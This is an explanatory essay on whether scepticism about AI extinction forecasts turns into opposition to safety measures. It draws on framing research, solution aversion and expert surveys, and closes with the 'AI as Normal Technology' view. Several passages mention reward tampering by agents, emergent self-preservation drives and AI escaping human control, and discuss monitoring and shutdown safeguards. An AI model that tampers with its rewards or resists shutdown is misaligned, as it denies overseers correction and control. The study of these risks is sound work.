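# How sceptics of existential-risk forecasts respond to AI safety measures, and what framing changes

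## What sceptics doubt, and how doubt could become opposition

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An existential-risk forecast is a claim about how likely AI is to cause such an outcome, and by when. Some people think the chance is high enough to justify far-reaching controls. Sceptics think the forecasts put the probability too high or the date too early, or are poorly supported. A sceptic in this sense may support or oppose regulation.

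A safety measure is any rule or practice meant to reduce harm from AI. The term covers both regulation, such as a duty to report accidents, and technical safeguards that engineers build into or around a system, such as testing, monitoring and the ability to shut it down. Believing a forecast, supporting a measure and acting on that support are separate, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A person can believe a forecast but oppose a bill because she thinks it useless, or support the bill for years without ever writing to a legislator about it. Getting people to act, for example by signing a petition, is called mobilisation, and it takes more than agreement or worry.

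Advocates of a measure also have to decide how to present it. Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue a message stresses. A near-term frame justifies safety work by harms already visible or expected soon, such as lost jobs or harm to children. A catastrophic frame justifies it by mass death, loss of control or extinction. Advocates often have a real choice here, because the same work can serve both ends. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long research agenda by two AI researchers, observe that most work of possible use against existential risk also bears on smaller safety and ethics problems. (They add a warning: a technique that works on today's systems and fails on stronger ones could breed false confidence.)

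### Four doubts

Sceptics doubt different things. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts some 35 objections into six classes. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who takes a side in the dispute and calls some of his opponents deniers, so his catalogue is a better guide to the range of objections than to the people who raise them. To predict what a sceptic will think of a safety measure, it is more useful to ask which of four things she doubts: the probability of catastrophe, its timing, its mechanism, or the chance of doing anything useful about it now.

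Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society and whom Yampolskiy quotes, doubts that catastrophe is likely. He says every doomsday scenario needs a long sequence of conditions and fails if any one of them is not met. If a scenario needed ten independent steps, each 60% likely, its probability would be about 0.6%. Yampolskiy replies that many different paths lead to a dangerous AI, so finding the weak link in one of them does little to rule out the danger.

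Doubt about timing is a separate matter, since a person can think catastrophe quite likely eventually but still centuries away. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the best-known proponent of the idea that such AI could threaten humanity. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) discuss the exchange in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, and they think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important it is to work on the problem today and how much such work could achieve.

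Sceptics also question how a catastrophe would actually happen. Yampolskiy lists the familiar objections: we can always turn the machine off, it has no body and so cannot hurt us, and it can remain a mere tool. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers two more careful versions. In one, the danger comes down to familiar human failings, and fixing those would keep it small. In the other, a catastrophe would have to pass several checkpoints, and humanity would have a distinct opportunity to intervene at each. The analysis finds neither compelling as a reason to give existential risk less attention. The checkpoint argument also assumes that somebody is watching at the checkpoints and has the means to step in, so a sceptic who relies on it has a reason to want monitoring and shutdown safeguards.

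The last doubt is whether safety work done now can be useful. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has set foot, and asked how anyone could work on the problem productively. People can hold this doubt however likely they think a catastrophe is. Yampolskiy describes a more pessimistic view, held by people who fully accept the danger and doubt that anyone can make AI safe. They are not sceptics of the forecasts, and they may see little value in technical safeguards while favouring a ban.

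Several of the objections in Yampolskiy's catalogue suggest that people who hold them would not be hostile to regulation. One is that short-term problems deserve priority over the hazards of future AI. Another is that regulation will prevent the problems, and it would be odd to believe that and oppose the regulation. Other objections do suggest hostility, such as the complaint that safety work is an overhead that slows research. We therefore can't infer much about a sceptic's attitude to regulation without knowing which objections they hold.

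### When a harm comes, and how bad it is

Writers on AI usually sort worries into "near-term" ones (biased algorithms, privacy, accidents with self-driving cars) and "long-term" ones (superintelligence, extinction). Prunkl and Whittlestone found that this division conflates four dimensions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. In public argument, the most damaging confusion is between when a harm comes and how severe it is.

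The two answers are independent. Some forecasters expect catastrophe within years, even though the risk is customarily labelled "long-term". Such early dates are not new. Critch and Krueger quote a 2016 survey of researchers with papers at a leading machine-learning conference. On average, respondents gave a 10% chance that by 2025 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That forecast was about capability rather than catastrophe, but the same respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run result, such as human extinction. Conversely, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from algorithms already in use could worsen inequality for a very long time, perhaps irreversibly, with the worst damage coming late.

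This confusion also affects research on messages. Suppose a researcher gives one group a text about job losses next year and another a text about extinction in 2070. The texts differ in both date and severity, so either could explain a difference in the groups' answers. "Catastrophic frame" is therefore a better name than the common term "long-term frame", because it refers to the severity and leaves the date open.

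### The claim about resistance

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to treating AI safety as the project of preventing extinction. They argue that this framing may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, could mislead the public into thinking that safety concerns nothing else, and "risks creating resistance to safety measures" among people who reject the forecasts. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, also wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press) that practical lawmakers may grow wary of what sounds to them like science fiction.

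If the claim about resistance is right, advocates who talk about extinction are losing support for ordinary precautions that sceptics would otherwise accept. The claim is plausible, but what evidence supports it?

The article's evidence is a systematic review of research papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a stage in a system's life, from design to decommissioning. The search, which they closed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers after excluding those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow field.

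They sorted these into eight types by the risk each paper addressed. The most common was noise and outliers, where classifiers fail because the input is corrupted or the labels are wrong. Next was lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing inside "black-box" systems. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, such as an agent tampering with its own reward signal, and this type includes the few papers that deal directly with existential risk. Some topics that concern people who fear extinction, such as AI systems whose goals diverge from human preferences, fall under larger types.

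So a great deal of safety research concerns present systems, though the proportions are debatable. "Robust" is a broad search term that brings in engineering work whose authors may never have seen themselves as AI safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also leaves out most preprints and all online forums, including LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Both choices lower the share of existential-risk work in the review. The broad finding would probably still hold in a wider search. It supports their second complaint well, that people are mistaken to think safety research is only about extinction.

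Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review does not test the claim that talk of extinction turns doubters against safety measures. It counts papers and does not measure how sceptics, legislators or the public react. The natural test is a survey experiment in which researchers randomly assign sceptics to read either a catastrophic or a modest justification for the same measure, then compare support. Random assignment would let them attribute a difference in support to the justification. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's wording, "risks creating", is suitably cautious, and the claim is best read as a hypothesis.

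### From doubt to opposition

The hypothesis leaves open how doubt would turn into opposition. There are at least four routes, and they predict different things.

The plainest is a lower expected benefit. Safety measures cost money and effort, and a person who thinks catastrophe unlikely expects to gain less from preventing it. An invented example, purely illustrative, shows how far this goes. A rule costs 10. It prevents present harm worth 6, and it also cuts by 1% the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 100,000. The cut is relative: if the chance without the rule is *p*, the chance with it is 0.99*p*. The expected benefit is then

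6 + (0.01 × *p* × 100,000) = 6 + 1,000*p*

and the rule pays only if that exceeds 10, which means that *p* must exceed 0.004, or 0.4%. Now change one number and let the rule prevent present harm worth 12.

| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Benefit if the rule prevents present harm worth 6 | Benefit if it prevents present harm worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 13 |
| 0.4% | 10 | 16 |
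| 1% | 16 | 22 |
| 5% | 56 | 62 |

If the rule in the middle column has a cost of 10, whether it is worth having depends on a person's forecast. Someone at 0.1% should oppose it and someone at 5% should support it, and neither is making a mistake in reasoning. Even the 0.6% from the ten-step chain is high enough to justify the rule, so a person can think most forecasts wildly exaggerated and still support it. This fits another result of the 2016 survey. The median respondent thought an extremely bad outcome improbable, but 48% of respondents wanted society to give research on minimising AI's risks more priority than it had, and only 12% wanted less.

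The benefits of the rule in the right-hand column exceed its costs at any value of *p*, even zero, so doubt about the forecast alone cannot justify opposing the rule. A sceptic would need a different reason, such as that the rule really costs 15, or that it will not prevent the present harm its supporters say it will.

The other doubts change different terms in the same calculation. If the catastrophe is 30 years away and future losses are discounted at 3% a year, the threshold for the rule in the middle column rises from 0.4% to about 1%. If the rule is expected to cut the risk by only 0.1% instead of 1%, the threshold rises from 0.4% to 4%. Neither change affects the result for the rule that prevents present harm worth 12.

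A sceptic may also reasonably distrust the whole procedure. If the assumed harm from the catastrophe is a thousand times greater, the threshold falls a thousandfold, to 0.0004%. With large enough stakes, almost any precaution is justified, and a method that approves almost anything is little help in choosing between precautions. This is a respectable reason to refuse to base a rule on a forecast, but it doesn't apply to rules that need no forecast.

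Opposition to that sort of rule would be a sign of spillover, in which doubt about a forecast lowers support for measures that would be worthwhile even if the forecast were wrong. Critch and Krueger described some possible causes in 2020. People could stop listening after too many unreasonable alarms, or take the subject less seriously than it deserves because they associate it with science fiction. The topic could also become political, so that people's views of AI risk follow from their party, as happened with climate change. Critch and Krueger feared for the discussion of existential safety itself. For spillover to occur, the loss of credibility must also spread to measures like accident reporting or tests of medical software. The label alone could cause that, if a legislator associates "AI safety" with films about killer robots and dismisses a proposal without reading further.

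A sceptic can reject a useful rule without any spillover, because a bill can combine several measures. If one bill contains an accident-reporting duty that she would welcome and a licensing scheme that she thinks pointless and expensive, she may vote against the whole bill, and the calculation above explains her vote. Researchers looking for spillover have to ask about each measure separately, and include some whose benefits don't depend on averting a catastrophe.

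Doubt could also become opposition in a third way, through distrust of the people giving the warning. Yampolskiy's collection of insults that sceptics have used against people who warn of AI risk includes "luddite" and "paranoid", but also accusations about motive, namely hype, opportunism and fearmongering. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a letter in *Science*, gave a reason for suspicion when they noted that major AI companies were purportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. A listener who hears an AI company warn about extinction may conclude that the company wants to advertise the power of its product or get rules that suit it, and may discount the safety measure along with the warning.

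Sceptics' motives also come under suspicion. Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers and executives have careers and stock options that depend on unhindered development, and he compares their assurances with those of tobacco companies. Distrust does not always lead to opposition to rules. Someone who thinks that AI companies warn about the distant future to avoid questions about the present may want stricter regulation of those companies now. The related distraction hypothesis, that talk of existential risk draws concern away from present harms, is a separate claim about attention, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* found that it lacked empirical support. If distrust drives opposition, people should react differently to the same measure depending on who presents it.

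### The reverse route: solution aversion

Opposition may lead to doubt, rather than follow from it as assumed so far. People sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, a tendency the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named solution aversion. The best-known evidence comes from climate change. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reported four studies, three on environmental problems and one on crime. Campbell and Kay wanted to know why Republicans in the United States were so much more sceptical of climate science than Democrats, and they suspected that the remedies explained more of the difference than the problem did.

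In the central experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then evaluated a policy to deal with the warming. One version stressed a tax on carbon emissions or some other form of government regulation, and another stressed the free market, with innovative green technology as an example. The experiment measured whether participants believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement indicated. Duke University's own account, *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), reports that 22% of Republicans believed this when the policy stressed regulation, and 55% when it stressed the free market. Among Democrats, the type of policy made no difference.

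That is a gap of 33 percentage points, even though the scientific statement was the same and only the remedy changed. Conservatives are not the only people who respond this way. In the study on crime, the proposed remedy for violent home break-ins was either looser or tighter gun laws. Participants who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen when the remedy was looser laws.

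The experiments were small. Duke University gives samples of 120 to 188 people, so if party and remedy divided the participants evenly, each of the percentages above rests on somewhere between 30 and 47 answers. Campbell and Kay themselves wanted larger samples and more specific methods. Kay has since returned to the subject with new experiments. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, started from issues on which the parties did not differ and paired them with liberal or conservative solutions. In four experiments, partisan differences appeared in how serious people thought the problem was. Some participants played the problem down when they disliked the solution, and others exaggerated it when the solution suited their politics, which the three researchers call solution attraction. (Their "spillover" runs from solutions to problems, and so differs from the spillover of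 doubt onto useful measures.)

None of these experiments was about existential risk from AI, so applying their result to it is conjecture. A person who dislikes government regulation might hear that the answer to AI risk is a licensing agency or a halt to development, and conclude that the risk cannot be as great as people say. Her scepticism would then be an effect of her opposition. Better arguments about probability would do little to change her mind, and neither would talking about lost jobs instead of extinction, if the proposal still included the licensing agency. A different remedy might, perhaps liability insurance or voluntary technical standards. Solution attraction would be the reverse, where people who already wanted to rein in technology companies find the forecasts convincing for that reason.

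This makes surveys hard to interpret. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked Americans about their belief in climate change and their support for one of two climate policies, cap-and-trade or a revenue-neutral carbon tax. Belief was correlated with support in every political group, and more strongly among the 433 Republicans than among the 458 Democrats. The researchers cautioned that opposition to the policies could be lowering belief just as plausibly as doubt could be lowering support. The same caution applies to any survey in which people who doubt AI catastrophe are less supportive of AI safety measures. To find the direction of the effect, researchers have to vary the forecast while holding the remedy fixed and see whether support changes, or vary the remedy, as Campbell and Kay did, and see whether belief changes.

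## A survey of 111 AI experts: doubt about catastrophe and views of safety work

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about catastrophic risk and safety work. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) A large minority thought the risks overstated, but few thought safety work a waste of time. If doubt about catastrophe turned people against safety measures, the experts who thought the risks overstated should also have tended to dismiss safety work.

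Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of them had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts with relevant experience, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. Academics made up 66.3% of respondents, people in industry 16.3%, and AI safety researchers 9.3%. Those percentages can't be shares of 111 people, but they fit a total of 86 exactly, presumably because some respondents stopped before the question about their job. If so, 14 respondents worked in industry and eight were safety researchers.

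To find out what experts object to, Field used 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field extracted the objections with Claude, a language model, and turned the nine most common into statements, grouped by Yampolskiy's classes of objection. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

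| Statement | Share agreeing | Mean, all | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
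| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

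(The paper's abstract gives 78% for the last statement. The figures here come from its tables.)

### Doubters who still want the work done

Field does not report how many respondents agreed with any two statements at once, but a minimum can be calculated from the totals. In the survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks are overstated and 17% thought safety work is often a waste. Even if everyone in the second group was also in the first, 26% of the sample thought the risks overstated but did not agree that safety work is often a waste. That is at least six in ten of the doubters. The survey also found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Because 43% and 77% add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents held both that view and the view that the risks are overstated. The two views are compatible, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify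 a precaution.

The pattern is strongest among the 14 industry respondents. Of the three groups, they were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, with a mean of 3.57, and the least inclined to call safety work a waste, with a mean of 1.86. Their ranking on the second statement could easily change, because academics averaged 2.29 and the gap would close if two industry respondents moved from "strongly disagree" to "agree". The difference between industry's own two means is 1.71 points on a five-point scale, so a few changed answers would matter much less.

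Field also found two clusters of beliefs that tend to go together. In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, we can switch them off if they misbehave, and the catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two distinct worldviews, which is too strong. The paper's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least 20% of the experts also combined beliefs from both clusters, saying that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned.

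Field built the diagram from the statements with the strongest correlations, and the statement that safety work wastes time does not appear in it. Respondents disagreed about this statement about as much as they did about whether the risks are overstated (standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.19), so their answers varied enough to correlate with other beliefs. If doubt regularly came with a low opinion of safety work, the statement should have been in the "tool" cluster. A weak link may still exist, since a sample this small could easily miss one.

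Experts who doubted catastrophe did tend to want AGI sooner. Field asked when humanity should build AGI, with answers running from "never" to "as fast as possible", and people with the "tool" view wanted it sooner. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 1.8 for those who wanted it never. We would expect this pattern if doubters oppose safety measures because they see too little benefit to justify the delay. But we would also expect it if people who want AGI soon persuade themselves that the risk is low, as solution aversion predicts.

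The 17% figure may not be reliable. The statement combines two claims, so someone who thinks that safety work slows progress but is well worth it has no good answer. That might be why safety researchers agreed with it slightly more than industry respondents did. "Safety work" is also vague, and a respondent may have taken it to mean making classifiers robust to noisy images, which hardly anyone opposes. The true share among AI experts is probably higher than 17%, because people who think the subject is a waste of time are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it. Field acknowledges that sceptics may have been less inclined to reply.

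The most important limit of Field's survey is that none of its nine statements mentions a law, a licence, an audit or a shutdown requirement. A person can approve of safety research and still oppose every bill that would make it compulsory. The survey is good evidence that experts who doubt catastrophe don't usually feel contempt for safety work, but it provides no evidence about their views on regulation.

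### Are the doubters simply uninformed?

Field suggests that the doubt may stem more from not knowing the safety research than from disagreeing with it. Respondents rated how well they knew several terms from the safety literature, and the least concerned were the least familiar with them. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or well.)

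Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to be less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. However, only about 25 people knew the term, so the 15% represents about four people.

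Interest could easily produce the same correlation, because people who already worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to read about it and learn the terms than people who think it far-fetched. The safety researchers may also strengthen the correlation, since they know the terms, reject the idea that the risks are overstated, and were recruited separately. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence were 1.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else's, which is a guess, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

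Some of the experts must also have accepted an idea without knowing the term for it. While 63% were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers, reports the same association. Those who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates of it, though the direction of cause is just as unclear. Asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 10.7% said "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". A majority therefore suspected that these concerns come largely from misunderstanding the research, whereas Field suspects that people who aren't worried haven't read the safety literature.

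Field's survey did contain an experiment that bears on cause. If ignorance produces doubt, then explaining the arguments should reduce it. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The passages were:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want
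- the technologist Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that deals mostly with other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid scenario of the near future
- a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline

After the reading, respondents were a little less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated and a little more likely to say that researchers should be concerned. Neither change was statistically significant, and the passages did not differ significantly from one another. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Field concludes that arguments backed by an expert were slightly better received than alarming scenarios or journalism, but concedes that this difference wasn't significant either. Asked what was wrong with the reading, one respondent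 complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts' worldviews are robust. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Given the spread of answers, an average over 22 people has a standard error of roughly a quarter of a point. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more precise, but probably not precise enough to detect the shift expected from five minutes' reading. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against the ignorance hypothesis.

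### More safety research, but no agreement to slow down

The survey by Grace and colleagues is part of a series that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run since 2016. Critch and Krueger's 2016 figures came from the first round. In each round, AI Impacts has asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. The share of respondents who wanted it prioritised more rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

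Researchers did not become more pessimistic over the same period. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome was still 5% in 2023. The year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then jumped to 2047 in 2023. Most of the rise in support for more safety research, about 20 points, had happened by 2022, when the typical forecasts of both probability and date had hardly changed. This only suggests that researchers have reasons for wanting safety research other than the forecast, because the respondents were different people each time and the 2023 survey drew on more conferences.

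AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the results of the next round, which respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, 72% now wanted more safety research. The median probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump even when few people change their answers, and the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Support for safety research again changed much less than the median forecast.

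The researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. If 72% want more safety research and 34% want slower progress, at least 38% want the research without the slowdown. Field's respondents were also divided over when to build AGI, but most agreed that safety work is worthwhile. A survey that asked only about slowing down would make researchers look far more opposed to safety measures than they are.

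The 2023 round also included a small test of framing. Some respondents saw a definition of AI safety research whose examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying long-term existential risks. Others saw the same list with one more example, measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Support did not differ significantly between the two groups. The lists differed by only one example and both mentioned existential risk, so a stronger contrast might have had an effect.

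Experts can also agree that a safety problem is important without thinking it should take priority. Respondents to a 2023 survey read Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many of the 77% in Field's survey who said that researchers "should be concerned" may hold a similar view.

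These samples also have gaps. AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% answered. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds names. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the 2023 survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This omission matters because ethics researchers who dismiss talk of extinction but want strict rules for present systems would be the clearest examples of people who doubt catastrophe without opposing safety measures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the extinction figures by noting that four differently worded questions got similar answers. That consistency shows that the figures don't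 depend on the wording of a single question, but it can't correct for who replied.

### What researchers worry about first

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and published the first results the following March, in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. Respondents' leading concerns were misinformation (77%), use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%).

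A year later, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) returned to the data in *What are AI researchers worried about?* to ask whether the public debate, with its extreme promises and threats, represented researchers' opinions. Portfolio reports the most quoted result, that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team member answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

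The 3% figure cannot support so broad an answer. A question about someone's main concern measures what comes to mind first, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still name misinformation, which she sees every day. In AI Impacts' latest round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals, still far above 3%. The UCL survey does establish that very few researchers think of AI's dangers chiefly in terms of extinction. Justifying a safety measure only by the risk of extinction would therefore miss the concerns that most of them put first, even if they had no objection to the measure.

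Specialists in AI risk are gloomier, but they also think safety measures work. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) is a press release about a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland of 272 such specialists. They judged 24 kinds of risk twice, first assuming that current trends continue and then assuming reasonable, cost-effective precautions. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of becoming catastrophic on current trends, and five with the precautions. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, which is far short of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could therefore accept these estimates and have good reason to want the precautions.

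### Estimates and policy views from the same people

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 120 AI experts with 400 registered voters in the United States. Participants rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation, and then answered two policy questions. The experts were researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The team invited 8,000 such researchers, offering $50 for ten minutes of their time, and 1.5% took part, a much lower rate than in Field's survey.

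Experts and voters agreed that existential risks are less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage. Experts rated the risks in general as less likely and less harmful than voters did, and existential risks in particular as less likely. The association between doubt and pace also appeared between the two groups, with experts keener to keep the present pace of development or speed it up and more voters wanting to slow it down.

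The experts were more sceptical of catastrophe than the voters, but a smaller share of them would let technology companies manage the risks (about 15%, compared with about 26% of the voters). More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental bodies. These results suggest that lower estimates of risk do not make people hostile to outside control in general. But the experts may know the companies better, and the two groups differ in much besides their estimates.

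The most recent poll of researchers found a similar pattern. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the technology publication Cybernews carried out in October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but only 29.1% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be somewhat or extremely negative. So at least about a tenth of the sample wanted a slowdown without expecting AI's long-term effect to be negative. This was a small poll by a trade publication, in which one percentage point represents about one person.

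Nobody seems to have published a table that sorts AI researchers by their estimate of existential risk and gives each group's support for specific safety measures, so all these minimum overlaps are substitutes for one. Field's correlation between doubt and the preferred date for AGI comes closest, but it doesn't measure support for any policy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected risk estimates and policy answers from the same people and published the anonymised data, so someone could check whether the experts who think existential risk least likely also prefer to leave companies in charge. However, their two policy questions cover only the pace of development and who should be in charge, not precautions such as accident reporting, which even a thorough sceptic might have reason to support.

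## "AI as Normal Technology": a sceptical case against some measures and for others

Field's survey did not show which safety measures a sceptic would oppose. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give their own answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. They reject some safety measures on this basis, accept others, and want several strengthened.

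Narayanan and Kapoor dislike being called AI sceptics. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they say they expect AI to have profound effects. They are sceptical of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and of forecasts that it will escape human control.

### The argument

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is roughly how well a system performs tasks, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. For a catastrophe, capable systems would also have to acquire great power, and people would then have to lose control of them. Many safety researchers think it is hard to stop capable systems from acquiring power, so they work on alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers or users intend.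 Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent systems from acquiring that power by limiting what they can reach and do.

"AI as Normal Technology" also doubts that AI will far outperform people, because people use AI too. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections and similar events, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

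"AI as Normal Technology" next argues that adoption is slow. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations adapt to them, and each stage has its own limits on speed. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because they first had to redesign their layout. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. On this view, AI does harm when people deploy it, and deployment in risky settings is slow enough for institutions to respond.

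The last premise is that ordinary means of control will be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a human approve every action would work, because it would turn into rubber-stamping or lose out to less careful competitors. They also don't want to leave safety decisions to the model. Engineers have many methods between these two extremes, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege", which limits a system's access to what its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have a reason to use these methods, since badly controlled AI is too unreliable to be good business. Among makers of self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo prospered, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. They want regulation to fill the gaps that business incentives leave.

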